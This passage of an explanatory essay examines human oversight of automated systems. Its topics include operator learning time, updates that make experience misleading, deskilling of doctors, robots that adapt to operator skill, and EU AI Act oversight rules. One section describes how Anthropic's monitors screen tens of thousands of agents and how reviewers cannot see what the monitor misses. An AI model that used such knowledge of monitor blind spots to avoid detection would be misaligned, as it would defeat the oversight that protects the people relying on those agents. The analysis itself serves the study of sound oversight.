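Even with good feedback, an operator needs time to learn how a system behaves. The Decoder article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 spent about a year at the top of an index of model capabilities from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Since another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks.

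Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic, or 140 hours in seven weeks. Sheridan and Hennessy's workshop report cited an estimate that becoming skilled at monitoring a typical system takes at least 100 to 400 hours. On these figures, someone who always switched to the leading model would barely reach the bottom of that range before having to start again.

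The warning signs of rare failures are even harder to learn, because users see so few examples. A heavy user with five sessions a day has 245 sessions in seven weeks. If a type of failure happens in one session out of 200, she will see it about once on average in that time, and there is a 29% chance that she won't see it at all.

These figures exaggerate the problem for most people, since users don't have to switch whenever a new model leads Epoch's index. Many stay with one company's product while its competitors trade the lead. Successive models from the same company may also behave similarly, in which case some of what a user has learned will still apply. Epoch's count doesn't measure how similar the models are.

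The turnover might speed up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic develops its AI systems about twice as fast as a year ago. METR had access to the company's internal data, but outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Faster development also may not lead to more frequent releases.

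Some experience seems to transfer between systems. In the tunnel experiment, people who knew some robotics but were new to the simulator were about as patient as the experienced group, though worse at directing the robot. Perhaps knowing generally how robots behave is enough to keep people from panicking when one pauses, but helping it effectively takes more specific knowledge.

### When an update makes experience misleading

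An update can make a user's experience with an AI system misleading, which can do more harm than having no experience with it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, so her experience now leads her to trust it where it fails.

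Bansal and colleagues had online workers play a game in which they checked 150 objects for defects with help from an AI called Marvin. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, and its mistakes followed a pattern, such as always being wrong about blue squares. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the correct answer computed, but they earned nothing for doing so.

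The true answers were random, so players could not get better at spotting defects and could only learn when Marvin failed. The game is therefore unusual in testing experience with the system separately from domain expertise.

After 75 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, the new mistakes all fell within the old pattern, so a Marvin that had failed on blue squares might now fail only on small blue squares. For others, Marvin started to fail on objects that it used to get right. Compared with players who got no update, the first group did better and the second did worse. The second group did worse even though their Marvin had become more accurate, because they had to learn a new pattern of mistakes.

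The table shows how low expected earnings can get for a player who has learned the old pattern perfectly and doesn't change her habits after the update. In the worst case, all of Marvin's remaining mistakes are new. The last row is for a newcomer who accepts everything.

| Player and situation | Marvin's accuracy | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced, before the update | 80% | $3.20 |
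| Experienced, no new mistakes | 85% | $3.20 |
| Experienced, all mistakes new | 85% | $0.20 |
| Newcomer who accepts everything | 85% | $1.00 |

In the worst case, the experienced player does worse than the newcomer. She still computes the answer for blue squares herself, though Marvin now gets them right, and she accepts all of its new mistakes. When the update adds no new mistakes, her outdated caution loses her only 20 cents of the $3.40 she could earn by trusting Marvin on the objects it has learned to handle.

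Players found out after every object whether they had decided correctly, so they could notice the change and relearn. A doctor who must wait a month to see whether a patient returns would relearn much more slowly. But real doctors know something about patients and can sometimes spot a bad prediction without knowing anything about the AI.

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary retraining produces updates of the harmful kind. They defined a compatibility score as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

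C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

Researchers trained simple programs to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set always improved overall performance, but the new versions failed on 24% to 60% of the cases the old ones had handled correctly.

The lowest score, a C of 0.40, needs some caution, because the new version can then be right as often as the old one only if the old one was right at most 62.5% of the time. Bansal and colleagues measured improvement by how well the programs ranked cases by risk, not by the share of correct answers, so the new version may have ranked patients better while giving more wrong answers. The examples are also much simpler than today's AI agents, but they do show that a system can improve overall and still start failing where users have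 learned to trust it.

Users also learn different things, so an update can harm one user without harming another. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tested updates fitted to individual users. The best version improved the balance between accuracy and compatibility by 60.5% for one user but only 3.9% for another. However, the users have labels such as "Husband" and "Own-child", so they seem to be categories in a dataset rather than people who had worked with an AI.

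### From one robot to 30,000 agents

All this concerns operators who can watch what their systems do. In August 2026, the most heavily used of Anthropic's internal platforms had about 30,000 AI agents running at once on research and engineering tasks, as Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic released the figure with its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which is meant to show the public, among other things, how well the company oversees its agents.

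According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic analysed more than a billion of the agents' decisions that month. That is roughly one decision per agent every 80 seconds. If each check took ten seconds, nearly 4,000 people would have to be checking at all times.

An automatic monitor instead screens every action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked at least 21,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' records afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further automatic review and passes about 50 of the most urgent to people. Staff presumably see much more than this of the agents they direct themselves.

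Unlike the operator of a single robot, the reviewers of those cases don't decide how long to let an agent struggle, since it has already acted. Their most important judgement is whether the monitor is choosing the right cases. This is hard to learn because they get clear feedback on false alarms but none on misses. Suppose that 200 transcripts in a week contain serious misbehaviour, and the monitor sends reviewers 50 transcripts, including 40 of those 200. The reviewers find a real problem in four cases out of five and will probably think highly of the monitor, even though it missed the other 160. Experience could therefore make them more confident in the monitor without making them better at judging it.

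Agents that run on the same model may share its weaknesses, so a mistake that seems minor in one agent could be occurring in thousands. Someone who knows a single agent very well might dismiss it. Anthropic says its monitoring is meant to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents.

Expert attention is already scarce. At Anthropic, human code review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A company in this position needs more people who can tell good code from bad, and needs its current experts to keep that skill.

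### Do experts lose their skill?

The best-known evidence that expertise might be lost comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to point out suspicious growths on the screen. They looked only at colonoscopies the doctors did without the AI, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

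The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. Sánchez regards this as an early signal, because the study wasn't randomised and covered only two short periods. Differences between the patients or the seasons, for instance, may have contributed.

The p-value of 0.0089 seems to have the same weakness as those in the tunnel experiment. A simple test that treats all 1,443 colonoscopies as independent gives exactly this value, but only 19 doctors performed them.

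A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

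| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it but made no significant difference to the experienced ones, much like the baggage aid that helped students more than screeners. After they stopped using the AI, neither group performed significantly better or worse than before they started.

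The inexperienced doctors' detection rate rose to 36.3% in the last phase, almost entirely because of a change in which doctors did the colonoscopies. Some of those with low detection rates did very few in that phase. If every doctor had kept their original rate, the group would still have reached 35.8%, so the increase is little evidence that they learned from the AI.

Pedersen and colleagues' results don't rule out a loss of skill either. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall in detection rate from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors had also gained about 17 months of practice between the first phase and the last. If they would normally have improved in that time, an unchanged detection rate could hide a loss. That may not be a big concern, because Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection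 rates stopped changing after their first 300 colonoscopies.

The two studies also measured different things. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using the AI for other patients, while Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the AI had been removed. As Pedersen and colleagues suggest, both results could be right if doctors search less carefully while they are used to having help and recover once they have to manage alone.

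The Polish situation is more relevant to oversight. An overseer normally works with the AI every day and needs her own skill when it misses something. Her skill might return after a few months without the AI, but that would do little to help her catch those misses.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found no decline even among doctors who kept using AI. According to Pedersen and colleagues' summary, detection rates in colonoscopies without AI held steady over three years. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better faster, and the weaker ones didn't change. But ordinary practice could have made up for any loss over that time. One study found a decline and two found none, so it is too early to say that AI makes experienced doctors worse. All three studies also concern a single visual task.

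### Learning a skill with AI at hand

Future overseers might also never acquire the skill. Anthropic tested this in a randomised trial (Shen and Tamkin, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026). Fifty-two programmers, most of them early in their careers, did short tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. Afterwards everyone took a quiz on the library without AI.

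The programmers with AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not significant, so on average they learned less without saving much time. The gap in scores is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01), but with 52 people its size is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points.

The programmers took the quiz right after the task, so the results can't show whether the gap would last. Someone who kept using the library for months might catch up. The assistant also only answered questions in a chat window. An agent that writes and tests the code itself leaves the programmer even less to do, so she might remember less.

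How people used the AI seems to have mattered a great deal. Those who left most of the work to it typically scored below 40%, while those who asked it for explanations, or wrote the code themselves and asked only about concepts, scored 65% or more, about as well as people without AI. But participants chose how to use it, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able, and telling the others to do the same might not have helped them as much.

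The largest gap was in the questions on debugging, or finding out why a program doesn't work. A programmer who supervises a coding agent needs this skill more than most, because she has to find the mistakes in code she didn't write.

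## What can design, training and rules do about differences in expertise?

Differences between operators matter less if the machine makes up for what the operator lacks. A robot could steer more firmly for a beginner, or report problems so that she doesn't have to notice them herself. Employers can also train operators, and lawmakers can set standards for them.

### Sorting operators by how they drive

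Some researchers have tried to measure an operator's skill and let the robot adapt to it. In *An Adjustable Autonomy Paradigm For Adapting To Expert-Novice Differences*, Lewis, Tastan and Sukthankar (2013) worked with robots that handle objects together while one person steers them remotely. The robots drop the object if they don't move in close coordination, and novices find coordinating them much harder than experts do.

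As Jiang and colleagues describe it, the system recorded measures such as how long people took and how often they sent commands, then grouped people using k-means clustering. This method treats each person as a point with one coordinate per measure. It assigns each point to the group with the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The robots then gave more help where the operator was weak. Jiang and colleagues say this improved performance but don't say by how much.

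The method groups people who behave alike, but they may not be equally skilled. It also returns as many groups as the researcher asks for, even if people differ only by degree. A single label can also hide a mixture of abilities. Lewis and Sukthankar (2014), in *Know Thy User*, scored people on navigation, manipulation and coordination, and counted anyone who passed a threshold on two of the three as an expert, so an "expert" could be poor at manipulating objects. Even so, the label was the main factor in which of two interfaces suited a person better. One interface let users create their own commands, and the other raised the robots' autonomy to reduce the workload.

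Jiang and colleagues suggest that a robot could estimate expertise from the operator's behaviour during a mission, but their data show how hard this would be. Novices in the tunnels intervened about 70 seconds earlier than non-novices, but timings within a group typically varied by about 107 seconds. If the two groups were equally common, a robot using the timing of one intervention would classify about 63% of people correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. With four interventions, it could reach 74% at best.

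### Does adapting to skill pay off?

Milliken and Hollinger, in *Modeling User Expertise for Choosing Levels of Shared Autonomy*, estimated skill continuously. Fourteen people drove a simulated robot around obstacles with a keyboard. The software initially assumed a 50% chance that the driver was a beginner. After each of 30 maps, it updated this probability from the number of collisions and the difficulty of the map, then chose one of four controllers for the next map. The controller that gave the most help slowed the robot near obstacles and steered it away from them, though the driver could override it by holding down a key.

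Drivers whom the software classified as likely beginners hit more obstacles, but this was expected because the software used collisions to classify them. They also took longer to finish, which is better evidence that they were less skilled, because the software didn't use their times.

Everyone then drove five more maps twice, once with the most helpful controller and once with the least helpful. The extra help cut average collisions from 3.1 to 1.6. Collisions fell by an average of 3.5 for the four people classed as beginners and 0.7 for the ten classed as experts. Milliken and Hollinger report this difference as significant (p = 0.037), but their test assumes that results varied equally in both groups, and the beginners' results varied about twice as much. Without that assumption, p is about 0.17.

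They also didn't compare adaptive control with giving everybody the same controller, but their averages allow a rough comparison. The extra help slowed both groups by nearly eight seconds over the five maps, which is about 2 seconds per collision avoided for beginners and about 11 for experts. If a collision is worse than an 11-second delay, everyone should get the most help, and if it is less bad than a 2-second delay, nobody should. Treating the groups differently is better only between those values. With a penalty of 10 seconds per collision, switching the experts to the least helpful controller would save each of them a net time of less than a second over all five maps. The averages come from few people, so these limits are very approximate.

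A robot that changes its behaviour to suit the operator can also make her experience misleading, much as a software update can. In pilot trials, drivers who weren't told which controller was active often didn't notice when it changed. They drove as if the robot would behave as it had on the previous map, and made mistakes. Milliken and Hollinger therefore displayed the controller's name on the screen.

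### Misjudging someone who is learning

A robot that rates people by their past performance can be slow to detect that they have improved. According to Jiang and colleagues, the system that Lewis and colleagues built doesn't take learning into account at all.

Suppose that beginners have a collision in 60% of runs and experts in 20%. By Bayes' rule, each run with a collision triples the odds that the driver is a beginner, and each clean run halves them. A driver who starts at even odds and has collisions in six of her first ten runs has a 98% probability of being a beginner. If she then suddenly drives like an expert, it takes another 12 or 13 runs on average before the software's estimate favors expert over beginner. Until then she gets help she no longer needs and has less chance to show her skill.

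The designer can make the software allow for change, for example by assuming a 10% chance before each run that the driver has switched categories. The software can then detect improvement quickly, but it is also more likely to misclassify an expert who has bad luck. Two or three clean runs are enough to reclassify the driver as an expert. A real expert will be reclassified as a beginner after two bad runs in a row, which will first happen after about 30 runs on average if she has collisions in 20% of them.

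Milliken and Hollinger's software tracked at least one user as she learned, giving her a low probability of being an expert for the first 15 maps and a higher one later. But all their users had a clear task and made mistakes that could be counted. The software would have far less evidence about a supervisor who watches a robot for an hour and intervenes once.

Designers can also give everyone the same aid instead of judging each person's expertise. *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators* (2020) compared two similar interfaces for controlling a robot remotely, one of which helped the operator with planning. The planning help reduced task time, and the operator's expertise no longer made a significant difference to performance. The study calls the aid a "performance equalizer", though a difference that isn't significant may still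 exist.

### Comparing progress with an ideal route

A robot can also respond to how the work is going, whoever is in charge. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes a controller that switches a robot between manual driving and autonomous navigation. The operator can also switch modes, and the operator and the controller can override each other.

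The controller compares the robot with an "expert", which is a route planner rather than a person. The planner has a map without unexpected obstacles or sensor noise, and it continuously calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The error e_t is this ideal speed minus the actual speed, and the controller smooths it over time:

E_t = α·e_t + (1 − α)·E_(t−1)

In the first version, the controller switched modes whenever E_t exceeded a threshold. Chiou and colleagues replayed earlier trials in which only people had switched modes, and chose the values of α (0.06) and the threshold (0.07 metres per second) that best reproduced the timing of those switches. The largest possible error is 0.1 metres per second, so if a robot that has been driving perfectly suddenly stops, the controller switches after 20 updates. In effect, these settings determine how long the controller waits,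 and they were fitted to the behaviour of ordinary participants, mostly students, rather than experts in supervision.

This version switched far too often in a pilot test. Its replacement used rules that also took account of the robot's direction. The new version did nothing while the robot was reversing, because the operator was probably trying to get the robot out of a tight space.

Sixteen people tested the new version in simulation. At some points sensor noise made autonomous navigation worse, and at others the operator had to solve puzzles while driving.

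| Who could switch modes | Average time | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 418 seconds | 10.4 |
| Operator and controller | 374 seconds | 13.6 |
| Controller only | 392 seconds | 3.1 |

The controller seems to have saved 44 seconds, but the operator-only runs came from an experiment with the same people seven months earlier, so the operators had more practice by the time they used the controller. When both the operator and the controller could switch, the controller made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches, and for four people it made none. It is hard to see how so few switches could have saved that much time.

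The controller alone did about as well with three switches as people did with ten, which suggests that many of the operators' switches were unnecessary. People who switched often in the first experiment also switched often in the second (r = 0.85), and the number of switches had no clear relation to how well they did. A system that infers skill from how often a person sends commands could therefore easily be measuring a stable personal style rather than skill.

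### When the robot and the operator fight for control

Chiou and colleagues then tested the controller on a real robot in a university building. Twelve people searched three areas for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that stood in for victims. This time the participants used all the control modes in the same experiment, in varying order, so practice couldn't favour one mode.

The advantage disappeared. People took 328 seconds when only they could switch and 350 seconds when the controller could switch too, a difference that was not significant. Driving manually throughout took 366 seconds.

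The operators sometimes departed from the planner's goal. One might drive closer to a hazard sign to read it, for example, while the goal was still the middle of the room. The controller counted the detour as poor progress and switched to autonomous navigation, and the operator switched back. Some participants found the controller intrusive, although many generally trusted it.

The more often the controller switched, the longer the run took (r = 0.68). Chiou and colleagues point out that the struggle for control may have slowed people down, or the controller may have switched more often for people who were already struggling.

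In this experiment, the controller made the needless interventions. Like a novice, it intervened because it could detect that progress had stopped but not why. Operators whose skill lies in knowing when to leave the standard route are especially likely to run into this problem. Chiou and colleagues suggest that the controller should infer what the operator is trying to do, explain its reason for switching control, and perhaps negotiate instead of taking over.

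### Systems that report their own trouble

Most participants in the tunnel experiment wanted the robot to ask for help. A robot can also report in advance how well it is likely to do. This might help newcomers most, because they have not yet learned what the robot can handle. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) raises the concern that an operator who trusts a robot too much may push it beyond its abilities.

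The operators who most need such reports may not use them. In *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) studied robots that assess their own proficiency. According to Jiang and colleagues, reports that didn't account for the operator's expertise led to problems with trust and performance, especially among novices, who ignored the robot's stated confidence. Jiang and colleagues add that such robots usually assess only their own part of the task. For example, a robot may correctly report that it can climb a slope with good guidance, but a novice may not realise that she can't provide that guidance.

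Requests for help have a different weakness, because a robot can request help only with trouble it detects. Suppose a robot fails 50 times in 1,000 tasks and detects 45 of the failures. The other five are silent, like the robot's mistake at the overlooked tunnel. Suppose also that an operator who watches closely notices 60% of failures, whether or not the robot detects them, and always responds to a request.

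| | Detectable failures missed (of 45) | Silent failures missed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No requests, operator watches | 18 | 2 |
| Requests, operator still watches | 0 | 2 |
| Requests, operator stops watching | 0 | 5 |

If the requests lead her to stop watching, she misses all the silent failures. But she misses 5 failures in total instead of 20, so the requests have probably still done more good than harm. They do more harm than good only if a silent failure is more than six times as harmful as a detectable one. That is possible, because a robot that doesn't detect its own failure will carry on, and the damage can grow until somebody notices.

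Her success rate would also be misleading. She responds to every request and finds real trouble each time, but she doesn't learn about the other five failures unless somebody checks the results afterwards. A better detector would reduce silent failures but also give her fewer chances to learn what one looks like.

The designer also has to set a criterion, like the operator's own, for how sure the robot must be of trouble before it asks. A robot that asks at the slightest doubt will miss few failures but ask many needless questions, and people may start answering them without reading, as many testers of a coding agent did with permission prompts. Users of that agent questioned its plans far more often than its individual commands, so a few requests about the direction of the work may get more attention than many about individual steps.

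Jiang and colleagues recommend more structured prompts for novices and fewer interruptions for experts. That seems sensible for routine questions. But fewer prompts also give an expert less reason to look at the screen, and experts can become complacent too. The robot would also need a way to identify experts, which is difficult for the reasons above.

### Practising with failures

Ordinary practice does little to prevent complacency because it includes so few failures, but trainers can add some. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people supervise a simulated plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some of them experienced rare failures of the aid during training, and they later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, although the training did not eliminate complacency. Participants who followed a false diagnosis also tended to check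 the aid's advice poorly.

Similarly, in the driving simulator, people whose car had reached its limits several times reacted sooner when it failed without warning. Neither study shows that the effect lasts for months, and a long run without failures could undo it.

Training with failures can also teach people to intervene too much. Suppose 80% of a robot's stalls clear without help, but only 40% do in the exercises because the trainer wants trainees to see plenty of real trouble. If the other numbers in the waiting rule stay the same, a trainee who learns the 40% rate will, at work, intervene after about 3 seconds instead of 21. The trainer should tell trainees how often stalls clear at work, or also let them watch ordinary runs.

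She also needs to see stalls that resolve on their own, which she can't see at work if she intervenes first. If a simulator shows her how each stall would have ended without her, she gets the prompt feedback that good intuition depends on, about both needless and missed interventions.

Employers can preserve some of the effect of training by staging failures during normal work. If a robot fails once in 200 tasks and the employer stages a harmless failure in one task out of 50, the operator will face a real or staged failure about every 40 tasks. She has more reason to keep watching, and the employer learns how many of the staged failures she catches. But employers can only stage kinds of failure that somebody has thought of, so an operator could become very good at spotting those and still miss a new kind.

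Training for people who use AI advice has a weaker record. Twenty hours of instruction didn't protect the physicians in Pakistan, and their trial couldn't show whether it helped at all. A simple test could have half the trainees practise on cases with planted errors while the other half spent the same time on lectures. Both groups would then have to be tested on correct and incorrect advice, because people who had merely learned to distrust the AI would reject more of both.

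### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that overseers can understand its abilities and limits, interpret, disregard or override its output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

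Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. Authority matters because an overseer can't act on her understanding without it.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of products already covered by EU safety law (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

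Neither article specifies how many hours of training an overseer needs or what an overseer must be able to do in a test. A single number of hours would make little sense for systems as different as a recruitment tool and a medical device. But without a standard, a deployer may cite professional certificates as evidence of competence, even though they don't show experience with the system.

The articles also contain little about timing. The overseer must be able to intervene, but she could meet every requirement and still step in too early or too late. A test of competence would have to include cases where the system recovers or is right, as well as cases where it fails, because otherwise the safest way to pass would be to intervene every time.

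The Act explicitly addresses complacency, but making operators aware of it is a weak remedy, because an operator who knows about automation bias can still have several other screens to watch. The deployer can do more by limiting the operator's workload and staging failures, and the duty to provide support could be read to include such measures.

The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Article 14 forbids deployers from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. If each person wrongly accepts 30% of false matches, and their errors are independent, only 9% get past both. But if two faces look so alike that everyone makes the same mistake, the second person adds almost nothing. Two people with different kinds of expertise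 would probably share fewer mistakes than two with the same training.

An overseer's competence can also become outdated when an update changes how the system fails, and the provider is better placed than the overseer to know what has changed. The provider could run the old and new versions on the same cases and give deployers a list of the kinds of cases that only the new version gets wrong. Overseers could then practise on those cases before they receive the update, which would take much less time than relearning the whole system.
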